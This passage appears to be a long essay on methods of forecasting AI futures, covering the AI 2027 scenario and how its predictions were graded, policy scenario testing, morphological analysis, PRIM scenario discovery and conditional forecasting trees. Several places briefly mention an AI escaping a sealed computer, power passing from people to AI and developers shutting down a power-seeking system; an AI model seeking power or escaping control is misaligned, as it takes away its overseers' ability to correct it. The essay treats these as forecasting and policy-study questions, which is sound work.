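His favourite example came from a war game for AI 2027. Someone suggested using very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors. Two governments negotiating a treaty could then ask each other's leaders every day whether they knew of any cheating, which let them make agreements that neither side would otherwise have trusted. The president in the game also used the lie detectors to test officials' loyalty. Many failed, and the resulting crisis led to a coup and a countercoup.

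Kokotajlo's own account is the only evidence that his method produced these interesting possibilities. Nobody seems to have compared scenario writers with people who spend the same time listing incentives or open questions. The lie detector idea also came from a group playing a war game, so it is better evidence for war games than for writing scenarios.

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes a mistake that a story might have prevented. Its author thought about Covid-19 in terms of doubling times and the number of people each patient infects, and expected lockdowns to make a bigger difference than they did. The difference was smaller because many people in countries without lockdowns stayed at home anyway once the hospitals filled up and their friends fell ill.

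Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose each patient infects 2.5 people in normal life and 1.25 under lockdown. After ten rounds of infection, a country without a lockdown has about 1,000 times as many new cases as a country with one. If fear alone reduces infections per patient from 2.5 to 1.5, the country without a lockdown has only about six times as many.

The author calls the mistaken forecast *incongruent* because it implied a world where hospitals overflow while people keep going to restaurants as usual. Anyone who tried to describe an ordinary evening in that world would probably notice the problem.

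The author finds a similar mistake in early discussions of AI risk. People thought a lot about whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, and too little about the possibility that companies would connect their systems to the internet because it was profitable.

But detailed stories aren't the only way to notice such things. A commenter pointed out that in 2015 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed, in general terms, the commercial incentive to release AI systems. Another commenter had criticised a written AI scenario for *sleepwalk bias*, the assumption that people won't react to a danger they can see. A story can therefore leave out people's reactions, just as an equation can. The author also acknowledged that these features may seem foreseeable only in hindsight.

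### Testing a policy by asking what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, recommends that anyone with a policy proposal test it by trying to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better.

Someone who calls for the "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may realize, when they try to write the story, that they have no idea who would do what. If the plan is to beat China to AGI, the writer has to explain what the United States does with its lead before China catches up. If the plan is to retrain workers, as governments did after earlier waves of automation, the writer has to name jobs that AI won't soon do as well. At every step, the writer should also check whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious opportunity, such as a country's chance to gain by breaking an agreement.

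Legal liability for AI companies does badly on this test. Suppose OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival and isn't sure whether its most powerful system is aligned. Using the system risks losing control of it, and shutting it down means giving up the lead. The threat of lawsuits would hardly affect its choice. The team accepts that liability may still be worthwhile as a small part of a larger plan, or in a future where the main danger is people misusing AI.

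The most convincing example is a flaw they found in their own plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder. When they wrote this down, they realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop it. They also changed their actual policy priorities.

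The team treats this as a minimum standard, like requiring a blueprint from a construction company before considering its bid. A good blueprint doesn't guarantee a good building. The writer of a proposal also controls the rest of the story and can keep adjusting it until the proposal works. For small policies, the team suggests starting from one's usual picture of the future and asking how much it had to change before the policy made a difference.

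AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, applies the idea on a large scale, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

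One reader objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The reader argued that presidential candidates competing over a frightening issue might well promise a takeover, and that the government has legal powers it could use. The scenario describes the politics in enough detail for a reader to notice the missing option, which would have been much harder to spot in a plan that said only "international agreement".

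### Objections to telling one story

Many people worry that a detailed story creates an illusion of certainty, and Kokotajlo agrees that this is a danger. He told jasmi.news that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", but he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens.

Such statements don't reach every reader. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the AI 2027 website, "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built. Having a year in the title makes that uncertainty harder to remember. The group also warns that someone who has written a concrete story may become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped over.

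Kokotajlo's remedy is to have more people write scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possible futures. The team held a contest for alternatives but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government.

Other critics doubt that anyone can know this much about the future. One argued on a forum that forecasters had got a few large things right, but that many attentive people had expected the same things and the details didn't fit. A defender replied that the details are mostly there to make the story concrete, not to be correct. Forecasters who have a broad distribution of futures in mind can best introduce it to outsiders by writing up one sample from it, because most people want a complete story rather than a discussion of variables.

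This is a good defence of writing stories, but it only partly fits AI 2027. The team chose events as best guesses instead of sampling them, and one story can't show how widely the possibilities vary. The team also says it aims for predictive accuracy, so it can't excuse every wrong detail as an illustration.

One AI forecaster was reluctant to write a scenario because they thought describing a single path would suggest confidence in it. They see the future as a cloud of possibilities that becomes harder to map with distance. Kokotajlo answered that he sees the future in much the same way and still finds scenarios useful. Another participant wanted the story so they could find where they disagreed. They doubted that power could pass quickly from people to AI without a forcible takeover, because every attempt to imagine the steps seemed to fail.

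Writing a story is a sensible way to test whether a branch is plausible. If repeated attempts fail to produce a plausible path into the branch, that is some evidence that the branch is unlikely, though the writer may only lack imagination. A successful attempt shows that at least one path seems possible, but it doesn't establish how probable the branch is.

A story might also help bring about what it describes. AI systems might learn from fictional takeovers in their training data, or companies might use the scenario to justify racing to build AI. Kokotajlo dismisses the first worry. He argues that if a few stories could turn an AI system against people, its makers should remove the stories but still not trust a system so easily turned.

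He says the second worry keeps him up at night a bit. Companies could cite AI 2027 to raise money, or to argue that they must cut corners because of China. He replies that they would find another excuse anyway, and that people need a warning to change course. These replies are in tension, because if the scenario can influence the public and politicians enough to matter, it can probably influence investors too. His case depends on the warning having a larger effect than the encouragement, which nobody has measured.

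Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, whose criticism jasmi.news summarises, argue that AI 2027 obscures people's power to change the outcome and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Ben Recht similarly objects that such forecasts present advocacy as evidence. Kokotajlo says the team had no particular lesson in mind and wrote what they expected to happen. AI 2027's two endings also show that a decision can change the outcome.

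But the method is biased even when the writer has good intentions. Unusual political action is rarely the best guess for any particular few months, so a writer who always follows the best guess will tend to leave it out, as with the yearly 15% chance of restrictions. In an earlier draft of the story, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. The real bill failed, and the published story contains no meaningful regulation. That may have been the most reasonable guess, but a reader could easily take it to mean that regulation was hopeless.

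### How the two stories have held up

The 2021 scenario did well on technology. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that AI systems would reason in written steps, that developers would spend more computing power on running them, and that some training runs would cost $100 million. He also predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and an independent estimate in June 2024 gave the same figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, a reader who missed the publication date could mistake the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

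He was less accurate about society. In the story, AI-powered propaganda and censorship help split the internet into separate ideological territories. Kokotajlo soon conceded that he had probably predicted this too soon, and according to Second Thoughts, he later acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. He also expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's Cicero had already ranked in the top 10% of regular players in an online league in 2022, although he noted that its method was less general than he had imagined.

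It is hard to know how much credit the format deserves. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have done as well, but most were too busy building AI or trying to make it safe. One reader responded in 2021 with half an hour's worth of predictions, including the correct prediction that AI would be good enough to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023.

Several reviews have graded AI 2027's predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found reality only about a month behind the story, but noted that the predictions so far were the easiest to verify. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) was harsher. The team compared actual progress with the story for each numerical prediction and concluded in February that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

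| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Most of the descriptive predictions were more accurate. AI agents that order food or book trips appeared but attracted few users, while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

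The team then adjusted the rest of the story using the 65%. January 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves January 2027 to December 2027. The end of 2027 similarly moves to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated that the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

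Forecasters at FutureSearch found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to what had happened. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

After METR's report on Anthropic in November, reality appeared to be ahead of the story instead of behind it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI is already accelerating progress as much as it does five months later in the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also interpreted the report as showing that reality was several months ahead.

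Less than two weeks later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was far behind the forecast. He used OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, AI 2027 implied that AI could complete tasks 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

Both comparisons could be correct. METR estimated the overall speed of progress, while Naam looked at how long a task AI can complete by itself in messy, real conditions. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of shorter tasks. Faster research drives the story of AI 2027, so METR's estimate seems the better test of the plot. Naam's seems more useful for judging whether AI can soon work without people.

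AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in its first year, but its record compares well with those of most other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

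### Why a story is hard to score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract that number from the stated probability, square the difference and average the squares across predictions. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a story contains 20 predictions and 16 come true. If the writer gave each of them an 80% chance, the score is:

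(16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 20 = 0.16

Suppose a story makes 20 claims and 16 come true. If the writer gave each claim an 80% chance, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) is 0.16. The score is 0.20 if the writer was certain of all 20, and also 0.20 if the writer gave each only 60%. The first writer judged the chances well, the second was overconfident and the third was too cautious, but all three could have written the same story. Without the probabilities, a reader can't tell whether the four errors show poor judgment or are what a good forecaster should expect.

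Counting correct predictions also requires deciding which ones deserve credit. The AI Futures Project marked a long passage on how companies train AI as accurate but noted that it had already been true at publication. Some predictions are vague enough to be graded in several ways. One reader gave the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" a B or B-minus because the story didn't specify how often. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits AI 2027 with predicting "something like" the 2026 fight over Anthropic's model Fable, but a stricter grader might give it no credit.

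The overall figure depends heavily on how the grader combines the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions in the February grading concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while weighting each category equally gave 58–66%. The team preferred the second approach because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power it uses. That is reasonable, but they could have chosen the weights before seeing the results.

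The grade also depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's time horizon for coding tasks had grown at 66% of the pace in the team's widely shared graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that matched the story. The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, after a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Progress during 2025 therefore only raised the speed-up to about the level they had originally estimated for the start of the year. AI Futures Project acknowledged that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

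A single pace figure makes sense only if events happen in roughly the order the story gives them. If the dangers arrive before the abilities that were supposed to cause them, speeding up or slowing down the whole story won't make it match events. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside project that follows 53 predictions, found after about a year that most predictions about capabilities were late. Those about safety and security were doing much better, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of unknown software flaws.

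The 53 predictions aren't independent tests, either, because many of them will come true early together if AI progress speeds up. Comparing them with other forecasts helps separate a writer's skill from such shared surprises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that asked people for numbers in advance. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. AI 2027's error on the same test was therefore common among forecasters rather than specific to storytelling.

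Writers could solve part of the problem by publishing a probability for each development. The AI Futures Project says it would be awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", and prefers to put such information in footnotes and supplements. A table at the end would be enough, as long as the writers filled it in before the events happened.

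## Using a few scenarios to stand for many, and combining the two methods

Many research groups write a handful of contrasting scenarios to represent all the other possible ones. They often choose these using *morphological analysis*, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. The analyst lists the important questions about the future with a few possible answers to each, strikes out pairs of answers that can't occur together, and picks a few of the remaining combinations.

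Working with pairs of answers keeps the job manageable. Four questions with four answers each give 256 combinations, but only 96 pairs of answers to different questions. Ruling out one pair removes the 16 combinations that contain it.

### Nine questions and five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used this method for its five scenarios. Its team listed 25 developments and kept nine as yes/no questions. One is whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers, and ruling out one pair of answers to two of the questions removes 128 of them.

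The team struck out some combinations because it judged them inconsistent. For example, it thought one developer could not be a year ahead of all others while the United States led China by less than a year, unless an international agreement coordinated development. It also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which it thought was unrealistic. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. That is a reasonable way to choose what to discuss, but it means that counting the scenarios can't show how often such models lead to disaster.

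The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. After advice from 20 experts, it arrived at five scenarios, some with more than one ending:

- The Plateau, in which progress stalls
- Big AI, in which a few companies make steady progress
- Diplomacy, in which a major AI incident slows development
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China back rival projects
- Take-off, in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent

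The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but added an ending with a long standoff after some of the experts they consulted found a standoff more plausible.

A public backlash against AI was among the original 25 developments but not the final nine. The team classed it as "upstream" because it affects the future by changing other answers, for example by making an agreement more likely. Leaving out upstream causes keeps the grid small but hides a reason why several answers might change together. The omission is serious if Jedlička is right about the importance of social reactions.

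### Four futures from expert ratings

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a computer for more of the grouping. Their fourteen questions covered technology, competition and control. The text gives the number of possible answers as 47, but the results list 46, which matches their total of 15,116,544 combinations.

They surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums about AI safety. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each answer was and 42 for how much impact it would have. They then paired the answers, averaged the ratings within each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs into four groups by how similar their scores were. Each group became the basis for a scenario.

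| Scenario | Advanced AI arrives | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | after 2062 | Countries turn inward and AI remains limited |
| Accelerating Change | 2042–2062 | Technology companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 2042–2062 | Many limited systems interact in ways that are hard to control |
| Emergence | before 2042 | An arms race leads to a sudden leap in capability |

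The likelihood ratings don't add up the way probabilities should. Respondents rated advanced AI 42% likely within 20 years, 66% likely in 20 to 40 years, and 43% likely in more than 40 years. Only one of these timelines can be right, yet the ratings total 151%. Kilian and colleagues had told respondents to rate each answer separately, so the ratings didn't have to total 100%.

Averaging the ratings also builds the conjunction fallacy into the calculation. AGI had a likelihood rating of 0.51 and a competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent.

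The grouping is also questionable because two answers can have similar scores without belonging in the same future. Respondents never judged whether any two answers went together. The study calculated correlations between ratings, but these don't give the probability of one event if another happens.

Kilian and colleagues say they wanted to map the range of plausible futures rather than predict one. One of their four scenarios, Emergence, involves early, sudden progress, though they rated it less likely than the other three. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect advanced AI well before 2042, which fits the dates in Emergence better than those in the other scenarios.

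### What falls between the scenarios

Neither set gives a probability for each scenario, so readers who find a weakness in a plan can't tell how much it matters. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but decided to focus on how each future could come about.

A small set of scenarios can also miss the most important combination. Suppose an analyst represents the three-question model with two scenarios. In one, AI systems automate research and governments reach an agreement, so the risk of an incident is 10%. In the other, neither happens and the risk is 5%. Both look fairly safe, but they leave out automated research *without* an agreement, which has a 40% chance of happening and a 30% risk of an incident. That combination accounts for 12 of the 15.5 percentage points of total risk.

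A scenario can safely represent similar scenarios only if the differences between them don't affect the outcome. Lumpability is a similar condition for grouping states in a Markov chain. Reading only the selected scenarios isn't enough to check whether the condition holds.

Energy researchers have measured how many scenarios they need in a field with good models. Frey, Cao and colleagues, in *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*, evaluated more than 11,000 scenarios for Germany's power system and concluded that a robust analysis needs well over 100. Using weather from several years affected the results most. AI futures may need more scenarios or fewer, but five would be surprisingly few for a subject people understand much less well than power grids.

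### Searching simulated futures for failures

With a suitable model, a computer can search the gaps between scenarios. In *robust decision making*, an approach that RAND researchers developed, analysts start with a proposed plan and look for futures in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend it when the future is too uncertain for planners to rely on a best estimate.

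The analyst runs the plan through thousands of simulated futures and marks the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Researchers call this search *scenario discovery*. Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that these conditions help planners hedge against failure. Lempert (2016) describes an application in which researchers tested plans for the Colorado River on 24,000 possible futures, using 26 measures of results such as water supply, energy and recreation.

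The most common algorithm is the *patient rule induction method*, or PRIM. It starts with a "box" that contains every run and gradually shrinks it. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a transport-planning tool, PRIM compares several possible cuts at each step and makes the one that most increases the concentration of relevant runs. For instance, a cut might remove the tenth of the runs with the lowest economic growth. PRIM is "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad choice does little damage.

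Two measures describe the resulting box:

density = failures in the box / all runs in the box

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

Lempert gives an example of a scenario with 75% density and 82% coverage. His third requirement is that people can understand the result. A scenario defined by two conditions is easier to plan for than one defined by eight, even if the second is slightly more accurate.

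The three-question model is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose a computer runs 800 futures, with 200 for each combination of automated research and agreement. The expected results are:

| Box | Runs | Incidents | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 800 | 100 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Automated research | 400 | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| Automated research and no agreement | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% |

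PRIM first removes the futures without automated research, which raises the density to 20%. Removing the futures with an agreement would have raised it only to 17.5%. PRIM then removes the remaining futures with an agreement, which leaves the combination that the analyst with two scenarios had missed. Each cut increases density but loses some incidents, so a person has to decide where to stop.

### A case with 882 runs

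EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates PRIM on data that Bryant and Lempert used to study American renewable energy policy. The uncertain inputs included the supply of plant material for fuel, the cost of turning it into fuel and how demand responded to prices. The policy did badly in 89 of the 882 runs, and these were the cases of interest.

All 45 runs in PRIM's first box were bad, so the box's density was 100%, compared with 10% among all the runs. But its coverage was only 51%, and it needed conditions on six inputs. An analyst could choose a looser box from an earlier step, or remove these 45 runs and search for a second box among the other 837.

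A perfect density is less convincing when a box is small, because PRIM tries many cuts and may have kept some that worked by luck. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this tendency to overfit among PRIM's drawbacks. A statistical test can help show whether a condition matters. Suppose dropping one of the six conditions would give a box of 50 runs, 48 of them bad. If that condition had no real effect, each of the 45 runs in the smaller box would have a 96% chance of being bad, and all 45 would be bad about 16% of the time (0.96^45), so the perfect density is weak evidence for keeping the condition.

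*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* also suggests running PRIM on every subset of the inputs, to see whether a simpler box would do almost as well. For nine inputs this takes 511 searches, which a computer can easily handle.

The method can also find several routes to one outcome. Snyder describes a study that set 12 influences on the world's energy system to high or low and ran all 4,096 combinations through a computer model. The study found four routes to widespread wind and solar power. The Centre for Future Generations' grid had only 512 combinations, but its team had no model to run them through, so it had to rely on judgement.

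Nobody appears to have published a full application of scenario discovery to AI futures. The AI Futures Project came close when it kept only the simulation runs that matched METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and looked at what those runs had in common. Someone could apply PRIM to the same runs, for instance, to find which inputs lead to a sudden leap in capability. Testing a policy would be harder, because timelines models mostly simulate technical progress and don't include governments or how their plans could fail.

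### Giving the box a probability

Density and coverage depend on how the analyst chose the runs. In robust decision making, the analyst usually spreads the inputs evenly over their plausible ranges, so a box's share of the runs can differ from its probability. In the 800-run example, the final box contains 25% of the runs and 60% of the simulated incidents, but it has a 40% probability and accounts for 77% of the real risk.

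To correct this, a forecaster can estimate the probability of the box directly and multiply it by the risk inside the box, which here gives 40% × 30%, or 12%. The forecaster uses sampling to find the branch worth estimating and abstract aggregation to estimate it, and can spend a week on one important branch instead of a minute on each of thousands.

PRIM can find only the kinds of failure that the model includes.

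### Which events would change a forecast?

Experts can also help choose branches when there is no model. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with *conditional trees*, diagrams that start with a forecast and then branch according to whether certain events happen. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

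Most interviews then followed one plausible path towards disaster through three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. At each date, interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. This division of labour makes sense, since experts may know what to watch for but have little practice writing such rules.

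Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, gave quick forecasts on the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose a shorter list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list.

To measure how informative a question was, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. One can measure the uncertainty about an event with probability p by its *entropy*:

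H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest when p is 50%. The score for a question is:

share of uncertainty removed = 1 − (average entropy after the answer / entropy before it)

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping many people from accessing their money, voting, travelling or using the internet. If that happened, their estimate of the extinction risk would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% to be consistent. Finding out whether it happened would reduce this person's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by an average of 25%, from 0.0079 to 0.0059.

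Few answers came close to that. The table gives average scores for the superforecasters and for a group of 11 experts who were more worried about AI. Each expert answered only some of the questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel or other basic activities | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
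| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AGI exists that is both capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm, whereas the experts also cared a lot about whether alignment succeeds. If that difference is real, the two groups could watch the same events for decades and still disagree. But only four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

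McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. For 2030, their questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Their questions for later dates were eleven times as informative, but that result is more likely to have arisen by chance.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new questions, because the same superforecasters had helped select many of them for being informative, while the researchers selected the website questions for popularity. One person can also dominate an average of eight. The superforecaster with the 25% score contributed about 3.1 of the 3.6 points for that question, and the other seven averaged 0.5%. Still, most of the new questions scored higher than every website question, so asking experts what would change their minds looks like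 a good way to find informative questions.

Questions with high scores are good warning signs, but they may have little to do with what a government should try to change. In the three-question model, learning whether AI systems will automate research removes about 11% of the uncertainty about an incident, while learning whether there will be an agreement removes less than 1%. But a diplomat can bring about an agreement, and an agreement greatly reduces the risk once research is automated.

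### Sixteen combinations

Finally, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions. For each of the 16 combinations, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The form made the 16 probabilities add up to 100%, which protects against impossible totals like those in Tetlock's exercise. It also showed the forecasters the overall extinction risk their answers implied.

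If all four events happened, the average risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times as high. Two of the events were experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens would soon be cheap and practical to make, and AI causing mass deaths with an ineffective response. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%.

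The 0.94% was up from an average of 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, and the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself might explain the increases. Tetlock's results make it believable that the exercise was responsible, but two people are too few to tell.

The process took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, and the experts were much less willing to judge questions than to suggest them. The researchers proposed using fewer questions or having language models do some of it. They also want to check in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted.

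### Forecasting from inside another person's story

Lifland and others connected stories and estimates more directly in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence. In groups of three, they then read one another's scenarios and made forecasts that assumed the early stages had already happened. For example, assuming the first three stages had come true, readers estimated when superintelligence would arrive, how likely humanity was to lose power, and how likely a good future was.

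These forecasts can show where two people disagree. Suppose Anna expects superintelligence in 2029 and Ben expects it in 2040. If Ben would also say 2029 after seeing Anna's first two stages happen, they disagree about the near future and will soon find out who is right. If he would still say 2039, they disagree about what happens later, and early events won't settle it. Without the conditional forecast, they might spend the whole discussion arguing over details of Anna's second stage that neither thinks important.

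Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback thought the workshop was a good use of their time, but they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers of a later version for a student group replaced the conditional forecasts with predictions for seven AI tests. They thought dropping the forecasts improved the workshop, but later decided that three tests would have been enough.

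Conditional forecasts may be tiring to make after hours of writing. They are also hard to interpret, because a detailed story contains many assumptions and the reader has to decide which matter. Ben's answer might depend mostly on a breakthrough in Anna's first stage, or on her assumption that governments do nothing. He could find out by changing one event at a time, which would turn her story into a conditional tree. Neither version tested whether participants' forecasts became more accurate.

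### Planning with and without probabilities

The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends using AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". It advises governments to prepare for plausible, serious and difficult scenarios, especially those nobody has prepared for, instead of debating exact probabilities. Language models wrote most of the review, under the direction of human researchers who checked the text.

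Some preparations make sense in almost any scenario, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. Others depend on when powerful AI arrives, so the review recommends choosing in advance which events should prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. For job losses, governments could wait to see the effects before spending heavily, provided they had already built the programmes to respond.

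This is sensible advice given how much AGI forecasts have moved. A plan built around a single date would have needed rewriting several times since 2025. But planners still need probabilities, because calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of how likely it is. Governments also have limited money. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if planners look only at how bad a scenario would be, they can justify spending almost any amount on it, at the expense of present problems and useful applications of AI.

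Choosing the plan with the best worst case can be just as misleading. Suppose Plan X costs $2 billion in ordinary futures and $10 billion in a bad one, while Plan Y costs $6 billion either way. Plan Y has the better worst case, but if the bad future has probability p, Plan X costs an average of 2 + 8p billion dollars, which is less than $6 billion if p is below 50%. Someone who chooses Plan Y to save money on average is assuming that the bad future is more likely than not, even if they never mention a probability. Plan Y may still be a good choice at a much lower probability for someone who can't afford a $10 billion loss.

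Plan X has the lower average cost at estimates of both 5% and 30%, so more research into the difference would not change the planner's choice. If credible estimates ran from 30% to 70%, narrowing them down might be worth a lot of effort.

Probabilities also affect whether a government can safely wait for warning signs. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments in better forecasting and testing that take time to mature, and accept that many would come too late if AGI arrives very soon. A government that sees a 5% chance of such an early arrival might reasonably fund the slower programmes first. At 50%, it should probably shift more of the money to measures that work within months, and do so before warning signs appear.
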